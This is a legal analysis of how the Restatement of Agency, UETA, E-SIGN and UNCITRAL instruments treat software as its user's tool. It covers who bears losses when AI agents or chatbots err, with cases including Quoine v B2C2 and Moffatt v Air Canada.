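# Software as a Tool in the Restatement of Agency, UETA and the UN Electronic Communications Convention

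## Why does the Restatement of Agency say that software cannot be an agent?

The law of agency governs what happens when one person acts for another. Three legal texts written between 1999 and 2006 address what happens when a computer program does the acting: the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA, a model statute for American states) and the UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. All three follow the tool rule, which treats the program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so that its acts count as that person's.

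The rule bears on whether a company whose software makes a deal or does harm is treated like an employer whose employee has acted or like someone who has used a machine. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts a case in which this mattered. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused the discount, the customer went to a civil tribunal in British Columbia, and Air Canada argued in essence that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected the argument. Under the tool rule, the chatbot was a tool that Air Canada used and was never its agent or servant.

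A Restatement sets out an area of judge-made law as numbered rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, produces it. An expert called the Reporter writes the drafts, which the Institute's Council and its membership must both approve. The American Law Institute (2025) addresses Restatements mainly to courts and words them as a judge would announce a rule, without the mandatory language of a statute. Courts need not follow a Restatement, but Balganesh (2022) notes in *Relying on Restatements* that law students learn to treat these books as "highly persuasive" and that courts in every US jurisdiction rely on them or cite them.

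The parts of a Restatement differ in authority, and the difference matters a good deal for software. The rule itself is printed in bold type and called the "black letter". Comments and illustrations follow, mainly to explain the rule, and then the Reporter's Notes give the cases and writings behind the text. According to the American Law Institute's *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025), the black letter and the comments represent the Institute's position, while the Notes are the Reporter's own work and nobody votes on them.

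### How agency works between people

Desai and Riedl explain authority with the example of an office assistant. At three in the afternoon, an employer hands the assistant a document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer says it's urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything.

Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent must put someone else's interests first. It arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The assistant and the employer meet every part of this definition, since the employer asked, the assistant took the job, and the employer can call it off at any time.

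People most easily overlook the element of control. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University and the Reporter for the third Restatement, illustrates it in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) with *Batzel v. Smith*, a defamation suit over a message that a website operator had published. The plaintiff also sued the site's commercial sponsor, which had given the operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not responsible for the operator's conduct, even though it hoped to benefit, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what appeared on the site.

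Once an agency exists, the agent's actual authority, defined in § 2.01, depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done. The employer in the example named no carrier, and the assistant chose FedEx at $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive carrier, given the urgency and the lack of instructions. If so, the contract with the carrier binds the employer, who must also repay any money the assistant spent.

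Apparent authority, in § 2.03, depends on the outsider's beliefs. Suppose the employer has told the carrier for years that the assistant arranges all shipping, but this morning privately forbade the assistant to spend more than $100. The assistant then books the $150 service without actual authority. The carrier can still hold the employer to the price, because its belief in the assistant's authority is reasonable and comes from what the employer told it.

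Two of DeMott's cases show that both conditions matter in practice. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a railway company sold scrap railcars to a man who wrote from an e-mail address at Recovery Express's domain. His cheque for more than $115,000 bounced, and the railway sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that an address at a company's domain indicates some connection with the company, but that if it were enough to create authority, even the night watchman could sign contracts for the firm. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's agent hired singers for recitals and promised them ordinary fees, although Edison had secretly limited the agent to fees that depended on each recital's takings. Nobody in the music business had heard of such terms for a recital, so the singers had no reason to suspect the limit, and Edison had to honour the promise.

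Under § 7.07, an employer is also liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as careless injury) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. This vicarious liability requires no fault by the employer. It applies only to employees, defined here as agents whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of their work. If the assistant decides to drive the document over and carelessly hits a cyclist on the way, the employer owes damages, however carefully it chose and instructed the assistant.

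The employer is not vicariously liable if the assistant delivers the document, then takes the car to visit friends for the weekend and hits the cyclist there. Under § 7.07, the assistant has entered on an independent course of conduct that is not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. The cyclist still has a claim against the assistant. Lawyers call this kind of departure a "frolic", a word that Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, traces to the English case *Joel v. Morison* of 1834. The result depends on what the employee intended, which becomes important when a program, rather than an employee, departs from its task.

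### What the rule covers and what only the comment covers

All these definitions assume that those involved are persons. Section 1.04(5) lists four categories of person, which Powell sets out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020): an individual; an organisation with the legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations; a governmental body; and any other entity with that capacity. The list does not mention computers.

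The black letter of that section defines "person" without mentioning software, which appears only in comment e. There the Institute wrote that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an ..." as the common law defines those roles. It added, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." The statement that programs fall outside the definition is therefore commentary, but the Institute's Council and members approved it, which makes it more than DeMott's private opinion. A judge who thought the comment outdated could still depart from it without changing the black letter.

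Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the comment's words "at present" to suggest that technological advances could lead to a different rule, and Powell likewise thinks they leave slight room for one. That reading is natural, but it fits poorly with § 1.04(5), where the test is legal capacity. However advanced a program becomes, some source of law has to grant it the capacity to own property or owe money. If a legislature did so, the program would fall within the fourth category without any change of wording, and the comment would be out of date.

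Kolt also points out that the Reporter's Notes offer thin support for the position on computer programs. They cite only one article, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and omit earlier scholars who had argued the contrary, including Leon Wein in 1992 and John Fischer in 1997. The criticism is fair, but it applies only to the Notes, which are the least authoritative part of the Restatement. Kolt accepts that the apparent consensus today is still the Restatement's view that AI agents are not agents at common law.

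### Capacity, and then assent and loyalty

Two different arguments support the comment, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The argument from capacity is that a program cannot have the rights and obligations that agency creates on every side of the relationship. An assistant who takes a secret commission from the carrier has breached a duty and owes the employer a remedy. The employer, in turn, owes the assistant reimbursement. If the assistant books the delivery without revealing that there is an employer, the carrier may hold the assistant personally to the contract. A program cannot owe anything, own anything or sue anyone, so many of these rules could not apply if it were the agent.

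Intelligence plays almost no part in the argument. A corporation can be an agent without having a mind, because corporate law allows it to hold rights and incur obligations. Animals cannot be agents, even though they have minds. According to Powell, the Reporter's Notes cover such "instrumentalities" far more extensively than organisations without capacity, and the examples include a dog that a robber used as a dangerous weapon and another dog that nobody could sue. DeMott notes that even a minor with minimal physical and mental ability can act as an agent, and can bind an adult principal to a contract that would not have bound the minor.

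The argument from assent and loyalty rests on § 1.01, which requires the agent to agree to act, and § 8.01, which requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Desai and Riedl hold that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human being. They add that agency law controls agents through the threat of liability, which deters people who want to avoid paying damages but has no effect on a program. According to Powell's summary, Sommer had earlier argued that a programmed machine has no volition, since it only responds to its programming and to outside inputs, and that it has no interests of its own. A duty to put the principal's interests ahead of one's own is therefore an odd one to impose on a machine.

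*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, makes a newer version of the loyalty objection, based on the number of parties who steer an AI agent rather than on machines' lack of interests. The company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user who types the request all shape what it does, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. The paper argues that this arrangement makes loyalty to one principal impossible, and concludes that AI agents would be unfit for the role even if the law made them persons.

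Either argument could fail while the other held. A statute could give a program capacity without resolving the problem of loyalty, and a program that accepted tasks in plain English and faithfully followed its user's instructions would still lack capacity. Sommer's description of a machine that merely follows its programming is also a claim about technology. Powell objects that it fits automated systems with fixed routines better than autonomous ones that handle unforeseen events. The capacity argument avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on what programs can do.

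### DeMott's explanation in 2006

DeMott defended the rule in the *Australian Law Journal* the year the Restatement came out, relying on capacity alone. DeMott wrote that a program cannot be a principal or an agent because it is not a person that can itself hold rights and be subject to obligations.

Ships are an awkward precedent for the Restatement's position, because maritime law allows people to proceed against a ship itself, as if it were the wrongdoer, and sailors and lawyers speak of "ships' agents". DeMott answers that this is a legal fiction with a limited use. A ship does not appoint anyone or direct the lawyer who defends it in court, so for the purposes of agency it remains an instrumentality. The example shows that the law can treat an object as a party for one purpose without making it a person for all purposes.

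Some programs enter into transactions by themselves once somebody has started them. DeMott put such a program in the same class as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, as a physical object that a person uses in dealing with others. UETA's official commentary likewise describes it as a tool. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

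DeMott then rejected the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic. DeMott gave little argument for this, but § 7.07 supplies one. An assistant who drives off for the weekend has left the employer's business to pursue their own. A program that sells goods at half price has no business of its own to pursue, so the user cannot disown the sale on the ground that the software was no longer working for them.

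Treating software as a tool may be hard on users in contract cases, but it can help them when the software injures someone. Vicarious liability under § 7.07 requires an employee who has committed a tort, and a tool cannot commit one. Someone hurt by a company's software therefore cannot use § 7.07 against the company and must find another ground, such as the company's own carelessness. Because there is no vicarious liability, the frolic exception to it does not apply either. The tool rule settles attribution, meaning whose instrument went wrong, but not whether that person is liable.

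The typewriter comparison also assumes that it is clear who is using the tool. With an AI agent, the parties may dispute this, as they did in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the maker of a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against Perplexity. It held that the user was the one who gained access to Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant", because the software ran in a browser on the user's own machine. The court did not decide what would follow if Perplexity exercised more control. The case arose under a computer-trespass statute and did not decide any question of agency law, but Wu connects it with comment e. Wu argues that if code cannot hold authority, the party that can hold and exceed it is the provider behind the code. On that view, the provider may well be the user's agent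 in the full legal sense, with a duty of loyalty, while its software remains a tool.

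## How do UETA and the UN Convention bind people to contracts made by machines?

If software cannot be an agent, a contract that software makes needs some other explanation. Contracts rest on agreement, which American contract law defines as "a manifestation of mutual assent" by two or more persons. When a company's buyer signs an order, agency law treats the buyer's assent as the company's. But when the company's computer sends the order and the seller's computer accepts it, no human assents to that purchase, and the computers cannot assent on anyone's behalf.

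A buyer who regrets the order could therefore argue that there is no contract because nobody agreed to it, or that the computer, not the buyer, placed the order. A rule that contracts are valid without human review answers only the first argument. Holding the buyer to the order also requires a rule of attribution, which makes the computer's message the buyer's. UETA and the UN Convention both state the validity rule in their operative text but leave attribution mostly to the official commentary.

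### UETA: the user's intention comes from programming and use

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) to remove legal obstacles to electronic dealing, and insisted that it was not a general law of contract. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and only to "transactions", meaning dealings between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs.

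Section 2(6) of UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review or action by an individual. The term is unfortunate because an electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Section 2(12) defines "person" with a list that includes individuals, corporations, partnerships and government agencies, and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity". Like the list in § 1.04 of the Restatement, it does not mention programs.

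Under UETA § 14(1), the parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other, even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. Section 14(2) also allows a contract to form through interaction between an electronic agent and an individual. Section 9(a) attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", which can be proved in any manner.

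Section 9(a) alone does not settle the case of the computer that orders at night, because the order is the buyer's act only if some rule makes it so. UETA's comments supply that rule. They describe a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and state that the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The comment to § 9 adds that a person's acts include those of the person's human agents and electronic agent. The purpose was to ensure that records are attributed to the person who operates or programs the machine, not to the machine itself.

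The comment to § 14 of UETA answers the objection that nobody intended a contract made by machines: "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". This places the buyer's assent earlier than the order itself. Under UETA, it is enough that the buyer set up a system to place orders of that kind and left it running, even if the buyer never assented to the particular order.

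UETA confirms the tool rule but takes it from other law. Its introduction says that the Act makes clear that machines' actions bind their users, but also that it leaves attribution to other law. The two statements are compatible if general law already treats the results of a tool as its user's. The drafters evidently thought it did, since they remarked that other law would ascribe the same order to the same person if it had been on paper. Seven years later, the Restatement's comment e gave lawyers a second statement of the rule, which is also commentary.

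### A sale between two computers

The drafters' main example is a carmaker, Automaker, that buys parts through electronic data interchange, a system in which companies' computers exchange orders in a standard format. Automaker's computer receives information within preprogrammed limits and sends an order to the supplier's computer. The order also falls within the supplier's preprogrammed limits, so the supplier's computer confirms it and processes the shipment without anyone at either company having looked at the order.

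Suppose Automaker then refuses the parts. Under § 9(a) the order is Automaker's, because the comment covers almost the same situation, in which a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information sends an order with its owner's name on it. The comment treats this order like one that a person types and signs by e-mail, or one that an employee types with authority. The name on the order counts as Automaker's signature. The supplier's confirmation is the supplier's act for the same reason.

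Automaker cannot avoid the contract by proving that none of its staff knew about the order, because § 14(1) does not require them to know. Its intention to buy comes from programming and using the computer. Under § 14(3), the ordinary law of sales determines the terms of the contract. UETA still applies if an employee of the supplier reads and accepts each order, so that only Automaker's side of the transaction is automated.

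An order is not attributed to Automaker if a hacker sent it, because sending it was not Automaker's act. The supplier may point to a security procedure, such as a code or encryption, to show that the order came from Automaker. UETA gives such a procedure no special legal force, so a court weighs it like any other evidence.

When a person deals with a machine, the person must still assent in the usual way. In another of the drafters' examples, a visitor to a website clicks "I agree" on a screen that limits the use of the site's information to personal purposes. The click makes a contract under § 14(2) because the visitor was free to refuse and knew that clicking would open the site. If the site had let an anonymous visitor in without asking for any agreement, there might be no contract.

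### E-SIGN: a condition without a definition

Congress passed its own statute, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in June 2000. Section 7001(h) in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter bars challenges to contracts in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent helped to form them. This applies only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

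E-SIGN makes legal attribution an express condition of validity, which UETA does not, but it gives courts less guidance on how to decide attribution. Congress did not define when an action is legally attributable. The definition of "electronic agent" in 15 U.S.C. § 7006(3) does not help, because it follows UETA's almost word for word and adds only that there must be no human review at the time of the action.

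The gap matters less than it might because § 7002(a) lets a state displace § 7001 for purposes of state law by enacting UETA in its 1999 form. Where § 7001(h) governs, a court must find an attribution rule elsewhere, and the Restatement's description of programs as instrumentalities of their users is an obvious candidate.

### The UN Convention removes one objection

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) prepares treaties and model laws for cross-border trade. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention in November 2005. UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) contains the text and an explanatory note by the Commission's secretariat. The Convention covers contracts between parties whose places of business are in different countries. It excludes purchases for personal, family or household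 purposes, and the parties can agree not to apply it.

The Convention uses the term "automated message system" for what UETA calls an electronic agent. Article 12 covers contracts between two such systems or between a system and a human being. A court may not deny such a contract validity or enforceability "on the sole ground" that no natural person reviewed each of the system's actions or the resulting contract.

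The words "sole ground" keep Article 12 narrow. A court cannot reject Automaker's order solely because nobody at Automaker read it, but if national law allows, it can still reject the order because the goods are illegal, the terms are too vague or the seller lied about the parts. The secretariat calls Article 12 a "non-discrimination rule" and concedes that general contract law did not appear to need changing. The drafters included the article because several countries had found similar statutory provisions useful.

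Article 12 of the Convention does not specify whose contract a machine has made. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce had a rule for attributing messages from automatic systems, but the Convention did not repeat it. The closest provision in the Convention is Article 4(d), which defines the "originator" of a message as the party by whom, or on whose behalf, it was sent or generated. In paragraphs 212 and 213 of the explanatory note, the secretariat reports UNCITRAL's view that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for any message it generates, and that automatic messages should count as coming from the legal entity for which the system operates.

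### Why UNCITRAL rejected the comparison with a sales agent

According to the same paragraphs, UNCITRAL considered and rejected an analogy between an automated message system and a sales agent. It was concerned that agency law can limit a principal's liability when the agent is at fault.

Suppose a human sales agent sells machinery at half price against the company's instructions. If the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, the company may be able to refuse the sale. If a court treated a sales program the same way, the company could argue that any faulty message fell outside the program's authority. The buyer would then have to investigate the limits of a program that the company had chosen and set up. UNCITRAL's position removes that argument, although separate rules on errors may still help the company.

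DeMott defended the Restatement on capacity alone. UNCITRAL was more concerned with what would happen to the other party if the law treated a program as an agent. The secretariat also mentions capacity, warning that nobody should read Article 12 as giving a computer rights and obligations. If a legislature made programs legal persons, that would answer DeMott's argument, but UNCITRAL's objection to the sales agent would remain.

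The Convention leaves agency questions to other law, so agency law still applies to automated trade. Suppose a purchasing manager connects the company to an automated ordering system without permission. The system is a tool, but national law's ordinary rules on authority determine whether the manager could bind the company by using it.

### The 2024 Model Law states the attribution rule

UNCITRAL put attribution back into the operative text in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Article 5 repeats the rule in Article 12 of the Convention and extends it to individual actions under a contract, such as an insurer's automated rejection of a claim.

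Under Article 7(1), the parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for attributing the actions of an automated system, for example by accepting the rules of a trading platform. If they have not, Article 7(2) attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's accompanying guide (2025) expressly applies the tool rule to AI. Paragraph 61 describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality", whose output the law should attribute to persons and never to the system. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in Article 5 in case it suggested that a system has a will.

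The harder problem is to identify the user. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that a party to the contract, or somebody acting for that party, programmed or operated the system. The new text assumes that companies also rely on systems that third parties design and run, and over which they have little control. Paragraph 66 of the guide therefore looks for the person with the strongest link to the action and lists factors that may be relevant:

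- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself;
- who gained benefit or value from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

A small manufacturer might subscribe to an AI purchasing service, setting a budget and a list of materials while the service provider controls the model and how it negotiates. The manufacturer deployed the service for its own purchasing and receives the goods, which favors treating it as the user. The provider's share of control favors treating the provider as the user. The guide does not rank these factors, but the manufacturer seems to be the user here, since the contract is for its materials and Article 7(2) does not require it to know about each step the system takes. The case would be closer if the provider bought materials in bulk on its own initiative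 and allocated them to customers afterwards. Even if the manufacturer is the user, it keeps any claim it has against the provider over the system's design or operation.

Article 7 also leaves agency law in place, so a person may use the system on behalf of someone else. A broker who runs a purchasing system for a client is the user under Article 7(2), and agency law determines whether the client is bound.

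Unlike UETA's comment, the Model Law does not specify where to look for a party's intention. Its drafters considered a provision for finding a party's state of mind in the design of the system and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, which is close to UETA's "programing and use". They left it out because national contract laws differ too much in what they require, and they trusted judges to find the relevant factors in each case.

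### Where these rules apply in 2026

UETA has by far the widest acceptance where it was meant to apply. Forty-nine of the fifty American states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, which considers how the Act applies when an AI shopping assistant buys the wrong thing. UETA's drafting body, now called the Uniform Law Commission, does not seem in a hurry to revise it. The seven projects announced in its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* in February 2026 included deed fraud and the ownership of pets after divorce, but nothing on UETA or AI agents.

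The Convention has 21 parties. UNCITRAL's status page lists Thailand, El Salvador and Iran as the latest to join, and the Convention entered into force for Iran in May 2026. China and South Korea have signed but not ratified it. The United States has neither signed nor ratified it, according to UNCITRAL's September overview (2026). Russia is a party but applies the Convention only when both sides of a contract have agreed to it. More than 30 countries had enacted the Convention's substantive provisions in their own law by 2024, so counting its parties understates its influence. An American company may also encounter it in a contract governed by the law of a party such as Singapore.

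It is less clear whether any country has enacted the 2024 Model Law, because UNCITRAL's overview tracks enactments of its model laws only up to the one it adopted in 2022. The Commonwealth published a model statute in 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, this statute should make it easier for member states to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the 2024 Model Law.

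UNCITRAL may also extend the attribution rule beyond contracts. In a note for the Commission's summer session, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) combined the Commission's six instruments on electronic commerce into a single draft text. The draft reproduces Article 7 and raises the possibility of making it a default rule for messages that automated systems generate in commercial activities and trade-related services. Such a rule would identify the person behind a message, but the draft keeps the clause that leaves the legal consequences to other law.

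## Who bears the loss when software does something its user did not expect?

Suppose a buyer tells its AI agent to reorder 100 units of a part at $10 each, and the AI agent orders 1,000. The seller ships them and bills the buyer $10,000 instead of the $1,000 it expected. The loss is less than $9,000 if the buyer can use or resell the other 900 units.

### If an employee had placed the order

If an employee had made the same mistake, the buyer would argue that the employee had no authority to order 1,000 units. An employee told to buy 100 cannot reasonably believe that the buyer wants ten times as many, so the employee has no actual authority. The seller then has to show apparent authority, based on something the buyer said or did that made the order believable. If the buyer had introduced the employee as its purchasing manager and had paid for orders of all sizes, the seller would probably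 win. But if the buyer had told the seller that this employee could spend no more than $2,000 at a time, the order would not bind the buyer.

An employee who commits the buyer to a purchase without permission is also liable to the buyer for the loss. If the buyer is not bound by the contract, the seller can generally claim against the employee for asserting authority the employee did not have. When software makes the purchase, neither side has anyone else to claim against, except perhaps the software's provider.

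### If software placed the order

Under the tool rule, the order is the buyer's, even if nobody could have foreseen the malfunction. The buyer cannot argue that the AI agent exceeded its authority, because a tool has none, so the remaining argument is mistake. In American contract law, a party who alone was mistaken about a basic assumption can usually cancel the contract only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault in causing it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Even then, the party cannot cancel if it bore the risk of the mistake. A court might well decide that a buyer who lets software place orders unchecked has taken that risk.

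Under both agency law and the law of mistake, the outcome depends on what the seller could see. A seller who relies on an employee's apparent authority needs a reason to believe the order was authorized, whereas a buyer who pleads mistake needs a reason why the seller should have doubted it. The difference matters most when the two companies have never dealt with each other. The seller then has little to show that the buyer authorized an employee to order 1,000 units, but it also has no reason to suspect that an order from the buyer's software is wrong. The tool rule therefore puts the loss on the buyer in a case where the seller might have borne it under agency law.

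### UETA and the Convention protect people from other people's machines

UETA § 10 treats a buyer's typing error much more generously than an error by the buyer's system. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrated the section with an order for 100 widgets that becomes an order for 1,000, either because the buyer's system changes the number or because the buyer mistypes it.

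Section 10(2) protects an individual who types 1,000 by mistake when ordering from a seller's website. The individual can undo the order if the website offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. This right covers only errors an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent. The comment calls a mistake by the electronic agent a "system error" and leaves it to the rest of the section.

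The buyer with the faulty AI agent might try § 10(1), which applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. Suppose they had agreed that the buyer's system would state its usual order size and the seller's system would hold anything more than twice as large. If the buyer's system stated the usual size but the seller's system failed to hold an oversized order, the buyer could avoid the order. Even then, § 10(1) might not apply, because § 10 covers errors "in a transmission between parties" and the AI agent chose the wrong number before it sent anything. Without such a procedure, § 10(3) leaves the dispute to the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

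Article 14 of the UN Convention makes the same distinction. A natural person who makes an input error in a message to another party's automated message system can withdraw the part containing the error if the system gave no opportunity to correct it. The person must notify the other party as soon as possible and must not have had any material benefit from the goods or services. UNCITRAL's secretariat explains that some legal systems require the mistaken party to prove that the other side knew or ought to have known of the error, which is almost impossible when a machine received the message. Article 14 does not help a buyer whose own software made the error, although that buyer faces the same difficulty of proof.

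The Future of Privacy Forum advises companies to build confirmation prompts and purchase limits into AI shopping agents, because users may otherwise avoid the resulting contracts under UETA, and no contract term can take that right away. This advice is good when a shopper types the wrong quantity into a retailer's assistant, but it overstates the risk when the shopper gives the right quantity and the software gets it wrong, since § 10(2) does not cover that case.

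*Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that the retailer's terms treat any order its assistant places as authorized by the customer, mistakes included. Section 10(4) of UETA prevents parties from contracting out of § 10(3), so a Target customer could still plead mistake, but a court could consider the term when deciding who had accepted the risk. The customer would still have a better case than the buyer of the 1,000 units, because the software that made the error belongs to the seller.

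### An exception when the seller should have noticed

UNCITRAL considered softening the rule for users long before it did so. Paragraph 230 of the Convention's explanatory note reports an argument from the drafting of the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, that it might be too harsh to hold users to erroneous messages their system generated in a way they could not reasonably have anticipated. The extent of a user's responsibility might depend, for example, on how much control the user had over the software. UNCITRAL thought it too early for a uniform rule and left national courts to develop the law.

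Under Article 7(3) of the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to defeat attribution, so the order for 1,000 units remains the buyer's. In the guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that other rules must deal with the unexpected outcome, such as the law of mistake, rules that excuse non-performance, or Article 8.

Article 8 is optional. The drafters thought that existing law could handle unexpected outputs and worried that a special rule might interfere with national contract law and trade customs, but they accepted that some countries might want one. Its starting point is that a business bears the risk of its own system's output. Under Article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions are met:

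- the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 covers programming errors and outside interference, but it is mainly meant for AI that works as designed and still produces a surprising result. The parties can agree on a different rule, and the article does not specify who has to prove what.

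The first condition depends on what the buyer could reasonably have expected, so surprise alone does not satisfy it. A buyer who told the AI agent to reorder exactly 100 units could hardly have expected it to order 1,000. The answer might change if the buyer had told the agent to stock up whenever the price looked good, or if the agent had already got two orders wrong that month. Information from the software's provider may also count, but according to the guide, a user may not understand it well enough for it to be decisive.

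Now suppose the seller has shipped 100 units to this buyer every month for three years. The seller should have called the buyer about an unexplained order for ten times as many, and so cannot rely on the order or claim the $10,000. Whether the buyer must still take 100 units is less clear. According to the guide, Article 8 can defeat a claim that a contract exists or that it contains a particular term, so a court might uphold a smaller sale or none at all.

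If the seller has instead never dealt with the buyer and ships orders of 1,000 units every day, nothing about the price or quantity looks odd, so the second condition fails. The buyer owes $10,000 and bears any loss on the 900 spare units, even if the error was unforeseeable.

An American court would probably reach similar results without Article 8, since the American law of mistake also depends on what the seller had reason to know. The case is harder when the seller's own software accepts the order and nobody at the company sees it. The Model Law offers little help, because its drafters dropped the proposed rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a machine acts. Singapore's highest court had faced that question four years earlier.

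### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

The dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) began in April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, the trader that keeps buy and sell orders on offer. Without the update, the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped quoting ether against bitcoin. Over six days the exchange ran short of orders.

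Two customers of the exchange Quoine had borrowed ether to trade with. Because the market was thin, Quoine's software treated their collateral as inadequate and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

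Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a mistake by one side makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of it. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if there was also unconscionable conduct. But everyone at B2C2 learned of the trades after they happened, so it was unclear whose knowledge the court should examine.

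Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its actions could be traced to the choices of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of it. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. It also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority accepted this finding and held that the trades were valid.

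The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its agreement with B2C2, under which completed trades were irreversible. Damages were left for a separate hearing.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He objected that a programmer could fail the majority's test only by foreseeing the particular error or by believing that every trade at that price must be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen in effect answered that question when he saw the trades the next morning and e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He would have allowed the cancellation because nobody had suggested that reversing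 the trades would harm B2C2 or outsiders.

The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to check the deals, and that a court should not add a right they had not bargained for. This argument is persuasive for ordinary price swings, but less so for a price 250 times the market rate. The majority's test also tends to favor a firm whose programmer did not think hard about strange outcomes.

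The two approaches could lead to different results for the 1,000 units. Suppose the regular seller's software accepts any order it can fill from stock. Under the majority's test, the buyer would probably lose unless the programmer, or whoever ran the software, knew or should have known that such an order could only be a mistake. Under Mance's approach, the outcome would depend on what a reasonable seller would have concluded from the order and the three-year history, which gives the buyer a fair chance. Neither approach helps the buyer against a seller for whom 1,000 units is routine. The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, so its test does not settle whose knowledge matters when an AI agent's output cannot be traced to a programmer's choice.

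### When a chatbot makes a false statement or a promise

The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant does not decide who pays for a mistaken purchase. The court expressly left contract and tort claims open, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out. Two chatbot decisions show how these claims can differ.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, was a tort claim. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page stating the opposite. Moffatt relied on the answer and paid C$1,630.36 for two flights.

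The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a contractual promise made by the chatbot. It found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the answer. The tribunal treated the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website" and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision comes from a small-claims body and does not bind courts, and Air Canada had offered almost no evidence. Still, the case shows that attributing a statement to a company is not enough to make it liable, because Moffatt also had to establish carelessness, reliance and loss.

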